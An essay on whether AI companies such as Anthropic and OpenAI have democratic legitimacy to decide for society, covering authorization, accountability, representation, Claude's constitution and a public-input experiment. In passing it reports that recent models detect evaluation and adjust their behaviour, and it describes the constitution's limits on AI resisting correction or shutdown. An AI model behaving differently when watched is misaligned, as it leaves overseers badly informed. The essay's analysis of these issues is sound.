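# Can AI Developers Speak for Society? Company Power, Democratic Consent and the Speed of Law

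## What do AI developers decide for other people, and what would make that legitimate?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier AI models, meaning those at or near the most capable level at the time. Their staff decide how the models behave and when the public gets them. Many people affected by these decisions have never bought anything from the companies, and nobody has voted on what the companies do. In a November 2025 interview with Anderson Cooper on the CBS News programme *60 Minutes*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people make these decisions. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Amodei said that no one had.

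Clips of the exchange circulated again a year later as if it were new. Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026), a commentary published on 30 November, dated it to "earlier this month". The Fortune reporter Sasha Rogelberg (2026) had written nine months before the commentary, in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, that the exchange was broadcast in November 2025.

Amodei's answer settles less than it seems to, because nobody elects the head of a car company either. Whether the lack of an election matters depends on what AI developers decide and for whom.

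### Six kinds of decision

- What values a model has. Anthropic employs a philosopher, Amanda Askell, who spends part of her time trying to teach its model Claude ethics and good character, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.
- When a model comes out, and with what information. OpenAI released GPT-4 with a 100-page technical paper and a 60-page account of its risks, but kept its training data and its size secret, as the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, points out.
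- Who may use it. Anthropic told CBS News that it had shut down an operation in which hackers, working with China's backing as the company believed, used Claude to spy on foreign governments and companies.
- Which uses the model refuses. OpenAI has set its image generator to turn down requests for pictures of celebrities.
- How fast development goes. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk of xAI publicly supported him, as International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could...* reported.
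- Which risks are worth taking. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10%. Amodei declines to give a number, on the ground that the danger depends on choices still to come. Anthropic goes on building.

These decisions vary greatly in importance. Few people will mind that Anthropic banned spies, and a missing celebrity portrait is a small loss, but the last item on the list affects everyone alive.

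### Selling or governing?

The argument that developers govern people as well as sell to them comes mostly from Lazar. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) defines its title term as computer systems that some people use to exercise power over others, and that largely determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be. In Lazar's sense, one person has power over another if she can change how the other's life goes, which options he has, or what he believes and wants. How much that power should worry us depends on how strongly it affects people, how much of their lives it affects, and how many people the same decision-maker affects at once.

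AI developers stand out for the number of lives they affect. Lazar observes that in an evenly divided electorate, someone who could shift each voter by a fraction of one per cent might decide the result, though no single voter would have felt much of a push. He cites evidence of this kind of influence from Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, who found that people who write with the help of an opinionated language model drift towards its opinions. That finding is far from evidence of a stolen election, but Lazar's argument doesn't require one.

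Governing is narrower than having power. Lazar defines it as settling on the norms by which an institution works, putting them into effect and enforcing them. Refusing a user's prompt fits this definition well. The company writes a rule about what users may make, its software applies the rule to every user at once, and users can't appeal. A kettle manufacturer, by contrast, can't stop anyone from boiling water for a purpose it dislikes. OpenAI presents such rules as an effort to align its models with human values. Lazar accepts that as partly true but adds that the company is also using the model to govern its users.

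A Townhall commentary takes the opposite view, arguing that no one should have elected Amodei or Altman because they already answer to the free market and to a government whose job is to regulate the effects of what they build. It adds that a society that voted on every invention would soon stop inventing. That point is fair, but none of the scholars discussed here proposes a referendum on each new model. The market is a real check on the companies because a customer who dislikes Claude's values can switch to a rival, but it does nothing for people who were never customers and whose jobs or safety depend on what the companies release. Government oversight was weak when Cooper asked his question. Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, so, as CBS News noted, the companies were largely left to police themselves.

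Townhall also concedes that democracy belongs in deciding who holds power and how far that power reaches. If Lazar is right that developers hold power over people, this principle covers them too. The disagreement is then about whether a given decision is a product choice or a rule for other people, and the answer will vary from one decision to the next. Lazar's standards become stricter as the stakes rise. Under them, a developer doesn't need a parliament's permission to refuse celebrity portraits, but it must meet a much stricter standard to accept a risk of catastrophe on everyone's behalf.

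### Legitimacy, authorization, accountability

"Legitimacy" has two senses, which people often confuse when arguing about AI companies. Normative legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind other people or shape their lives. Power has sociological legitimacy when the people subject to it believe that its holder has a right to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the sociological sense to Max Weber, who held that a regime is legitimate when its participants believe in it.

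A power can have one without the other. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites evidence from China, where Fu, Xu and Zhang found that legal form alone made respondents see policies as more legitimate, online censorship among them, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. An AI company with a well-drafted rulebook might win belief in the same way. A poll showing that the public trusts a developer is therefore evidence of sociological legitimacy and says very little about the developer's right to decide. (The political theorist David Beetham takes a middle position: power is legitimate when one can justify it in terms of the beliefs of the people under it. Their beliefs then supply the standard, which the power may or may not meet.)

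The usual democratic view is that the right to decide for other people comes from authorization, a prior act by which those people, or a body they recognise, grant that right. Lazar compares authorization to consent. My consent makes it permissible for you to borrow my car only if I know what I am agreeing to, you and others can tell that I agreed, and I can change my mind. Authorization needs the same features, but a whole community gives it, through institutions.

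He illustrates the need for publicity with a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies each one privately and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders you to pick up some rubbish that you didn't drop. She cannot show that anyone appointed her, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority, although it tried to. An AI company is worse placed than the constable, since no town has even tried. Its users have ticked a box accepting the terms of service, but that is one customer's consent to a contract. It can't license the company to impose a risk on the customer's neighbours. (Whether a company might still represent people who never chose it, for instance by writing their values into a model constitution, the document that states what values a developer trains its model to have, is a separate question.)

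Authorization comes before a decision, and accountability comes after it. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", which may be a parliament, a court, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and justify it, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Tony Rost (2026) applies this account to AI governance in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and calls the three conditions information, debate and judgment.

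Bovens argues that accountability requires at least the possibility of consequences. Without it, a person is only supplying information. He defines consequences broadly, to include a ruined reputation as well as a fine, and an ombudsman with no power to punish can still be part of an effective arrangement if parliament acts on her findings. By this standard, the *60 Minutes* interview was a weak form of accountability. Cooper could question Amodei and viewers could judge him, but Amodei chose to appear, could have declined to answer, and risked nothing worse than bad publicity.

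### Why good decisions aren't enough

A developer that decides well may still lack the authority to decide. Lazar separates three questions about any exercise of power: what the power is for, how it is exercised, and who exercises it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) illustrates the "who" question with a magistrate, Smith, who may set a defendant's bail conditions, and Joe, who may not, even if he would set exactly the same ones.

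Lazar's best example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when health authorities wanted phone apps to trace patients' contacts. The apps would work properly on most phones only through a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had designed. The companies chose a decentralised protocol, which protected privacy but left the apps unable to support human contact tracers. Lazar leaves open whether this was the right balance, but finds it hard to believe that the companies, rather than the health authorities of democratic countries, had the authority to decide.

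AI developers could defend some of these decisions with Joseph Raz's account of authority. Raz held that an authority is legitimate when people comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A developer could argue that it knows more than its users about which chemistry questions are hazardous, so a user who accepts its refusals will do better by her own standards. This argument has some force for refusals. It has much less for decisions to accept a risk on behalf of bystanders, who bear the outcome but have no directive to follow.

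Lazar rejects competence as a sufficient basis for power, but he allows for emergencies. A good enough end can outweigh the objection to unauthorized power if no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable, though the people who were passed over still have a grievance. That seems about right for AI developers at present. When no public body has taken on a decision, someone at the company has to make it, and it is better made carefully. This gives the company a reason to act for now, but not a standing right to decide. How long that reason lasts depends partly on whether the law is really as slow as people say.

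Bovens treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because publishing a document does not oblige anyone to answer questions about it. The public learned a good deal from the 160 pages published about GPT-4 but had no forum for questioning the developer. Information about frontier systems may also be unreliable. Rost points to recent models that detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so a developer could disclose everything it knows and still leave an overseer badly informed.

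The same goes for alignment, the technical work of making a model pursue the right objectives and behave safely. Even if a model met its objectives perfectly, people could still ask what gave anyone the right to choose them. Abiri supports this point by comparing AI with social media. The platforms made it far easier to speak, organise and find an audience, but the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Meta responded with its Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews content decisions and publishes its reasons. Abiri argues that such a body can improve how Meta moderates speech but cannot justify Meta having so much power over it.

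The comparison with social media is suggestive, but it doesn't separate the question of who should decide from the question of how well they decide, as Abiri wants it to. Social media had bad results as well as good ones, and Lazar notes that Meta's own researchers had long recognised the harm in ranking posts by how much users engage with them. Some of the anger may therefore have been about results, and a company with a better product might avoid it. The contact-tracing case separates these questions better, because one can accept that the companies chose well and still ask why the choice was theirs.

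These tests apply to governments too. An elected government does much better than an AI developer on the question of who decides, but it can fail on how it decides. Abiri draws on Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who catalogued automated tools that US agencies used to determine eligibility and impose sanctions in ways that people could not follow.

### Expert, interested party, decider

An AI developer may testify as an expert, argue as an interested party, or decide for other people. Much of the confusion about companies "speaking for" the public comes from failing to distinguish these roles. Developers don't need to be elected to testify or lobby, but Cooper's question was about deciding for others.

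Take a release decision. A company has finished a model, and its testers find that the model could help scientists to develop vaccines and could also help someone to make a biological weapon. (Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests each new version of Claude for dangerous abilities, told CBS News that it is usually the same capability.)

When the testers report what the model can do and how sure they are, they speak as experts. Their knowledge justifies that role, and listeners need some way to check it. Amodei has said that people can verify some of his warnings now, while others depend on the future and will not always prove right. That is a reasonable position for an expert, and a good reason to have outside testers examine the model too.

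When the company argues that the release should go ahead, or that the law should permit releases of this kind, it is an interested party. It needs no mandate for that, since any firm, union or citizen may argue for what suits them. But it owes the public candour about its stake, and the rest of the public needs a fair chance to argue back. Money affects both. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors, as Rogelberg reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had earlier accused people of using Anthropic's report of an AI-run cyberattack to frighten legislators into regulating open-source models out of existence. LeCun worked for a competitor, so he was an interested party too, but neither side's interest shows that its argument is wrong.

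The company must then decide whether to release the model or hold it back. Release exposes people to the weapon, and delay may deprive them of the vaccine, so the company decides for others even if it does nothing. To be legitimate, the decision needs more than expertise and candour. The people who bear the risk, or a body they recognise, must authorize it, and a forum must be able to question it afterwards and impose consequences.

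In US medicine these roles are already separate. The manufacturer of an AI medical device supplies the evidence and may argue for approval, but the Food and Drug Administration decides, and it can later order a recall or withdraw its authorization. Rost rates accountability there as strong on all three of Bovens's conditions, though that is one analyst's judgement. Most of these devices are narrow systems whose performance the agency's reviewers can still assess. The agency had not authorized any generative devices, so nobody yet knows how well the arrangement would work for a frontier system.

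## Can a company represent people who never chose it?

An AI developer might conceivably represent people who never chose it. A member of parliament acts for the constituents who voted against her and for the children who couldn't vote, and a guardian acts for a child who never picked him. So the lack of an election doesn't settle whether a developer can represent people, which depends on what representation requires.

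### Four ways to represent someone

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the book that most later theorists start from, separates several things people mean by the word. Four of them matter for AI developers. (She also discusses symbols, in the way that a flag stands for a country, but no developer claims to be a flag.)

- Authorization, a right to act that people grant beforehand. No public has given this right to OpenAI or Anthropic.
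- Accountability, having to answer to people afterwards. Developers answer to boards, investors and courts, and to the wider public mostly when they agree to an interview.
- Resemblance. An assembly represents a country if its members are like the people who live there. Claude operates in dozens of countries, but a team in San Francisco determined its values, as Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out.
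- Acting in people's interest. Someone represents you if she looks after what is good for you, "in a manner responsive to" you, as Pitkin puts it.

Claude learned from an enormous body of human writing, so a defender could argue that the model resembles the public even if its trainers don't. This argument is weak because people who write a lot are a skewed sample of humanity, and Anthropic then trains the model further to give it the values Anthropic wants. Nobody would have needed to write a constitution for Claude if the values it learned from that writing were good enough.

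Developers' strongest claim to represent people is that they act in people's interest. Pitkin allows a representative to go against people's wishes, though not persistently, and requires the representative to justify doing so in terms of their interest. A developer's staff may care about the public and judge its interest well. But the claim is weak on responsiveness, because nothing obliges the company to change course or even reply if people object to a release.

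Elected governments can also fail to represent people. Pitkin considered authorization and accountability formal matters because a legislator can win her seat fairly and face the voters on schedule without serving anyone's interest in between. A well-meaning company might do more good than she does, but voters couldn't remove it.

### Claims that people can turn down

The political theorist Michael Saward more readily accepts that representatives can be unelected. In *The Representative Claim* (2010), he treats representation as a claim that others accept or reject. Whoever makes the claim describes a group in a particular way and presents a would-be representative to an audience as standing for the group so described. The description may be nothing like the actual group.

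OpenAI came close to claiming that it represents humanity when it wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It portrays humanity there as wanting artificial general intelligence (defined in the charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work) and wanting everyone to benefit from it. But humanity is about eight billion people, some of whom would rather nobody built such systems.

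For Saward, a claim to represent people is democratically legitimate, at least provisionally, if enough of the people it concerns accept it under reasonable conditions for judging it. One of his examples is the singer Bono, who said that he represented many Africans who had no voice and who hadn't asked him to. On Saward's account, Bono's claim could still be legitimate, depending on how those Africans judge it.

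A developer does badly on this test because most of the people concerned have never heard the claim, so they can't have accepted it. In a Daily Maverick column, Steven Boykey Sidley quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who says that "basically six people" are determining the future for eight billion without their consent. Harris adds that the heads of the top labs privately put the chance of human extinction at 20%, and asks whether the eight billion know it. He doesn't name them, so the figure deserves caution, but his question is fair.

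Rejecting a developer's claim to represent people also changes very little. OpenAI could release its next model on schedule even if half the world disowned it. Bono only wanted to speak for Africans, and his claim would end if they disowned him, because politicians would have a reason to stop listening to him. Developers also make decisions for people, so a refusal would have to be able to block those decisions. Saward's account therefore suits a developer's lobbying much better than its release decisions.

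Amodei doesn't claim to represent anyone, and he told Cooper that nobody had elected him. But a company that makes decisions for people it doesn't claim to represent needs some other justification, and its defenders offer four.

### Consent by purchase

The market argument goes like this:

1. Developers gain influence only by selling things that people choose to buy.
2. People who buy a product accept the decisions that went into it.
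3. So when enough people buy, the public has accepted the developer's decisions.

A Townhall commentary calls the free market "a different form of democracy", in which entrepreneurs learn whether their ideas are popular. It concludes that AI development is already democratic in that sense, even if what people buy often contradicts what they say.

Having customers doesn't let a company represent the public, because a customer can't consent to risks on her neighbours' behalf. Even customers consent to little, because a person who pays for help with spreadsheets hasn't expressed a view on how fast the company should build the next model.

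People live with many products they never chose, as pedestrians do with cars, and a defender of the market argument can point to this. But any consent pedestrians have given came through legislatures, which set speed limits, license drivers and make them carry insurance. Townhall relies on the same arrangement when it leaves the effects of AI to government regulation. For bystanders, then, the legitimacy of the market argument depends on the law, and the argument is weak wherever there is little regulation.

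Boykey Sidley doubts that the law can do this job for AI. Governments could ban poisons and child labour, he argues, because those harms are relatively easy to measure, but nobody can trace an opinion back to the chatbot that nudged someone towards it. He overstates this, since Jakesch and colleagues did trace a drift in opinion to an AI model. But he is right about individuals. A citizen who suspected that a model had changed her mind would struggle to prove it in court.

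Townhall warns against voting on every invention, arguing that fear outweighs everything else and that few people can picture what doesn't exist yet. This is a pretty good argument against referendums, and Boykey Sidley, who wants a vote, admits he has no idea what the ballot paper would ask. But voters rarely decide such things one at a time. With drugs, for example, they elect a legislature, which sets up a regulator to rule on each one. Townhall praises the American founders for filtering democracy through representatives, and an AI regulator would be an example of that.

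Townhall also separates legitimacy from competence and holds that an economy runs on competence. If so, the market's success at picking good products can't give developers the right to decide for people who aren't in the market.

### A mission to serve everyone

According to the argument from mission, a company that has promised to serve humanity represents humanity. OpenAI makes such a promise in its charter, and Anthropic's stated mission is to ensure that the world gets safely through the transition to transformative AI. The argument is that a company bound by such a promise will decide in humanity's interest, and Pitkin counts acting in people's interest as a way of representing them.

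The word "bound" is a problem because the company wrote the mission, interprets it and can propose to rewrite it. Beneficiaries can sue a legal fiduciary, such as a trustee, but ordinary people have no such power over OpenAI. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with enough shares can sue to enforce that balance.

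Abiri adds that voluntary principles last only until they become inconvenient. For example, he writes that OpenAI spent two years insisting that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI, then announced personalized ads in January 2026. His own footnote gives a milder version, in which Altman had called advertising "a last resort" but had not ruled it out. Still, users had no say in when OpenAI introduced ads.

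Making money can also become part of a company's mission. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in Anthropic's model constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, that commercial success is central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. This may well be true, but the reasoning makes it hard to name a profitable decision that the mission would clearly forbid.

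A defender can answer that a public mission still constrains a company. Employees join because of it and can resign when the company betrays it, and reporters quote it back at executives. So a company with a mission is probably safer than the same company without one. But this pressure comes largely from the company's own staff, so the public would be relying on people who own shares in the company and mostly live near each other to object on its behalf.

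### Knowing best

One argument for letting developers decide is that many of the decisions are technical and developers know more about their models than anyone else does. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), answers arguments of this form by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Estlund's question is especially relevant here because much of what developers know doesn't settle the decision. An Anthropic researcher may have the best available estimate of how much a model would help someone make a weapon. But how much of that danger to accept in return for faster vaccines depends on what people value, and a nurse or a farmer has as much standing to judge that as the researcher. Developers don't claim to have mastered the technical part either. Askell and colleagues expect some of their current thinking to look misguided later, and perhaps "deeply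 wrong".

In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, Angelo (2026) quotes Amodei telling the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that there is "a certain randomness" to who ends up running AI companies. Amodei also said that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". People who got their positions partly by luck may still know a great deal, but they can't cite how they were selected as evidence that they are the right people to decide.

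The best reply is that legislators and voters know even less, and that ignorant decisions about dangerous technology can kill people. This is a serious reason to give experts a large role, as witnesses and as the staff of public agencies. It justifies leaving the decision with the company only if nobody else could acquire the knowledge, and companies cause some of the gap themselves, as OpenAI did with its secrecy about GPT-4. There may be good reasons for such secrecy, including security, but a company that withholds information from the public can't then use the public's ignorance to justify making the decision itself.

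### Someone has to decide

Of the four, this is the argument that Anthropic itself leans on most:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it.
2. If a careful company stays out, a less careful one will take its place at the frontier.
3. No public body is making the important decisions at present.
4. So a careful company does better to build the technology, and to make the decisions that come with it, than to stand aside.

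Askell and colleagues state the first two steps in almost these words and call Anthropic's strategy "a calculated bet". Their argument depends on the condition "if powerful AI is coming regardless". Every developer can make this argument about every other developer, and if they all do, each is building partly because the others are. The more people with money act on the belief that AI is inevitable, the truer it becomes. The reply is that a single company can't escape this by leaving, since its rivals would carry on. That seems right to me for any one company, but much less so for several companies acting together, or for a government that could stop them all.

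If the whole argument works, the company has the kind of excuse that Lazar allows for in emergencies, like someone who comes upon a car crash and directs traffic until the police arrive. She would lose that excuse if she blocked the road to keep the police away. A developer that relies on necessity must therefore want a competent public body to step in, and must help that body when it does.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution*, the web edition of the same document, that a wiser and more coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It still takes "full responsibility" for its actions. On Bovens's account of accountability, though, taking responsibility means answering to someone, and Anthropic doesn't say to whom in that passage.

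### The hard case: Claude's constitution

Anthropic has plainly worried about illegitimate power, including its own, so its constitution is harder to criticise than one from a company that had never considered the problem.

Anthropic published the text in January 2026 and uses it in training. By Abiri's count it is 79 pages long. It replaced a much shorter list from 2023 that drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Most of the text explains reasons to Claude, because Anthropic hopes that a model that understands them will better handle cases that no rule covers.

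Askell and colleagues write that Claude acts for three kinds of "principal": Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Anthropic generally gets the most trust, though the ranking isn't strict, and users have some protections that operators can't remove. Askell and colleagues explicitly give Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say when principals disagree about safety. Government regulation, which Anthropic must comply with, influences those processes from outside.

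Anthropic distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties such as the general public, whose interests it should give weight to. In Pitkin's terms, Anthropic wants Claude to act in the public's interest but gives the public no way to make Claude responsive to them.

The passages on power are the most impressive part. Askell and colleagues say one of the worst possible catastrophes would be an illegitimate seizure of power by a group of humans, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself". Anthropic reasons that people who seized power used to need soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that enough refusals could stop them. AI could remove that check by doing the work instead. So Anthropic wants Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

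To judge whether an attempt to gain or use power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether the process is fair, whether checks such as elections, courts and a free press still apply, and whether the people involved act openly. Anthropic does reasonably well by these standards. It grew by building products, which it lists as a fair method alongside winning elections. It is subject to the courts and press scrutiny, and it publishes a good deal. But these standards concern how someone gained power and what restrains it, not directly whether the people subject to that power agreed to it. A company that grew by selling good software and remained answerable to the courts could meet them while coming to decide a great deal for everyone.

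Claude's refusals could also achieve only so much. Claude may decline to help Anthropic with something it finds wrong, but it must not undermine Anthropic's legitimate ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. If Anthropic decided through its official processes to train the refusals out, Claude shouldn't sabotage the attempt. Anthropic sensibly sets this limit because nobody can yet verify that a model's values are good enough to let it resist correction. But the arrangement therefore protects the company's official processes from a rogue employee better than it protects the public from those processes. Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms meant to stop its official channels from training Claude in harmful ways, and it hopes to make it easier for outsiders to trust its conduct.

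Abiri grants that the document is serious and written in good faith. He objects that transparency is not authorization, since publishing a text doesn't make its authors accountable to the people it affects. He considers the reply that someone has to decide and that Anthropic at least does so thoughtfully, but answers that thoughtfulness doesn't confer democratic authority.

Abiri also claims that such a thorough document closes off public debate because it appears to resolve questions that should stay open. This is less convincing. A developer with two pages of secret rules would settle the same questions without giving critics a text to quote. Askell and colleagues call their text "a perpetual work in progress", and Abiri's essay is an example of the debate that publication makes possible.

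He is on firmer ground about what the document leaves out. It covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily" have the same constitution in their training. Abiri treats this as an admission that the constitution doesn't govern military models, which is somewhat stronger than what Anthropic said. Either way, the public can't read the rules for the uses where it may have most reason to care. (When Anthropic later clashed with the Pentagon, the limits it defended were contractual, in Abiri's account.)

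The name "constitution" is also open to criticism. A political constitution protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, as an essay in Lawfare points out, but Anthropic wrote this one with Claude as its primary audience. Anthropic says in the document that it found no perfect word and meant something closer to what "constitutes" Claude, as in a person's constitution. Yet it also gives the text "final constitutional authority" over any conflicting guideline, which is a legal idea. The text does not limit who may amend it, so Anthropic can revise it alone.

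Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, recommend that Anthropic base its undefined ethical terms on human rights law, including the Universal Declaration and the UN Guiding Principles. This would give the values a source outside the company, one that governments negotiated, but the improvement would be modest. The 2023 version already drew on the Universal Declaration, and Anthropic still chose which parts to use and what they meant for a chatbot. A right to privacy doesn't determine when a model should refuse to look someone up, and the company would still decide that unless some outside body could correct it.

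Anthropic comes closest to making a representative claim of Saward's kind in a passage on ethics. Where full neutrality isn't possible, it aims for judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". Asking the stakeholders could test whether they are comfortable, but whether their answers would give Anthropic a mandate is a separate question. The acknowledgements name the outsiders who gave detailed comments, including law professors, AI safety researchers and a bishop. These people may have improved the text a great deal, but nobody appointed them to represent the stakeholders.

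### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, also sets out how the company wants its models to behave, but with more rules and less philosophy. It arranges instructions in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of developers who build on the models, and then users' requests. The two companies have written very different documents, but both put themselves at the top.

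OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in how they justify their role. OpenAI's charter commits it to using any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This is a serious answer to the worry that every developer builds because the others do, but OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival has come. Anthropic argues more from necessity and admits that its circumstances are bad. OpenAI's claim to be humanity's fiduciary is bolder, so it needs more support from outside the company, which the charter doesn't supply.

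### What companies can offer without a mandate

In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* (2022), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal ask whether technology companies could make up for the lack of democracy in global AI governance. They argue that companies may strengthen values that democracy depends on, such as transparency and accountability, but currently lack the right kind of authority to democratize AI governance themselves.

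Companies can still do plenty without anyone's vote. A developer can publish its test results, let outsiders examine a model before release, give reasons for its refusals and set up a way to appeal against them. Each step would make a public overseer's work easier, but none gives the company a right to decide. A company that voluntarily allows inspections can also stop them unless a law says otherwise.

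Erman and Furendal's focus on global governance also raises a problem for the companies' critics. Abiri argues that AI governance has a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to settle the principles that govern AI behaviour. If so, letting a government decide would only partly fix this deficit. The US Congress could authorize a release on behalf of Americans, but Kenyans didn't elect Congress, and a dangerous model could harm them just as badly. Congress would have a far better claim than Anthropic to decide for Americans, but it would need other governments' agreement before it could claim to decide for anyone else.

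## Does consulting the public give a developer a mandate?

A developer that nobody has authorized could ask people what they want. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all done this, and they got advice but not a mandate, because each company chose the question and stayed free to ignore the answer.

In the best-documented attempt, from 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public input into AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. They then trained a model on the result.

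### How Collective Constitutional AI worked

At the time, Anthropic trained Claude on a list of short principles, using a method called Constitutional AI. For each prompt, a grader model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and training pushes the model towards the responses the grader picks. Anthropic's staff had written the list. *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's own account of the experiment, acknowledges that this gave developers an "outsized role" in selecting the model's values. But anyone can write a principle in plain English, so the public could in theory supply the list instead.

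Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they did it:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. It couldn't match them by race, because its tools didn't track that.
2. Participants went to Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The organisers put up 21 statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing principles. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
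3. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible. That left 275.
4. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying together the share of each group likely to agree with it. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.
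5. Statements that scored above roughly 0.723 went into the constitution. The researchers merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions for the grader, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. It kept everything else the same, down to the random seed, so that only the constitution could explain a difference between them.

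*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The scoring in step 4 partly addresses this objection, because a statement that everyone in the larger group supports still fails if the smaller group dislikes it. The researchers chose the formula for that reason. But it protects only minorities that the software identifies as a voting group, and the software found just two groups.

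The organisers also set the cut-off of 0.723 so that the public's constitution would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's, which had 95. They worried that training might fail on a very different text. That is a sensible engineering reason, but it means that the company's document determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

They also screened out people who weren't familiar with generative AI. According to Anthropic, participants had to have talked about it with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, people were confused and wrote off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. That still leaves out a large minority, who had no say in how chatbots would treat them, and hearing of ChatGPT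 is a lower bar than reading about generative AI and discussing it.

The search for consensus also removed the hardest questions. One statement would have had the AI put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another would have had it put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both failed because the two groups disagreed. The researchers didn't ask participants how to trade one principle off against another, and left that to the model. So the public settled the points on which it already mostly agreed, but a mandate matters most where people disagree, because any decision there goes against what some of them want.

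### What the public's principles changed

The researchers estimated that the two constitutions overlapped by about 50% in their concepts and values. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and its principles more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Abiri describes the same result as 50% divergence. The figure is rough because the researchers tagged principles with one- or two-word summaries and matched them by hand, and some of the matches were borderline.

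The two models were about equally capable. On a broad test of knowledge and language, the public's model scored 72.3% and the company's 72.4%. On school mathematics, the scores were 85.6% and 85.2%.

The clearest difference was in bias. The researchers asked the models questions that didn't include enough information to answer, and checked whether they relied on stereotypes instead. The public's model did so less on all nine social dimensions tested, and the gap was especially large for disability. Anthropic calls the overall difference "clear but small".

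Human raters also compared the models in conversation. Anthropic reported no significant differences in how helpful or harmless people found them. Huang and colleagues report that the company's model scored 22 points higher on harmlessness under Elo, the rating system used in chess, and that this was "only just" statistically significant. On the usual chess scale, 22 points would mean winning about 53% of the comparisons, so the difference is small on either account.

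A publicly written constitution may not make a model speak for the public. The researchers put opinion-poll questions to both models and compared the answers with those of real Americans. The public's model matched them slightly less well than the company's did, by two to three percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public's model declined to give opinions more often, in line with the public's demand for impartiality. If they are right, the model resembled people less because it did what they asked, and people may want an AI system to behave quite differently from how they behave themselves.

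Even if the public writes excellent rules, a model may follow them only loosely. In this experiment, the researchers had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its new constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate such constitutions, noted that the question still needed investigating. Anthropic also used the same database of prompts to train both models, and later called this "likely a mistake", since some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts.

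### What Anthropic did with the result

Anthropic trained a research model on the public's constitution but adopted very little of it in the models it released. When it launched its Claude 3 models in 2024, the company said that it had added one principle from this research to their training, which encourages respect for disability rights.

When Anthropic announced Claude's current constitution in January 2026, it said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but didn't mention a public process. Abiri complains that the new text neither mentions the 2023 experiment nor applies its lessons. In his view, Anthropic's researchers showed that democratic input works, and the people responsible for its products "ignored the evidence".

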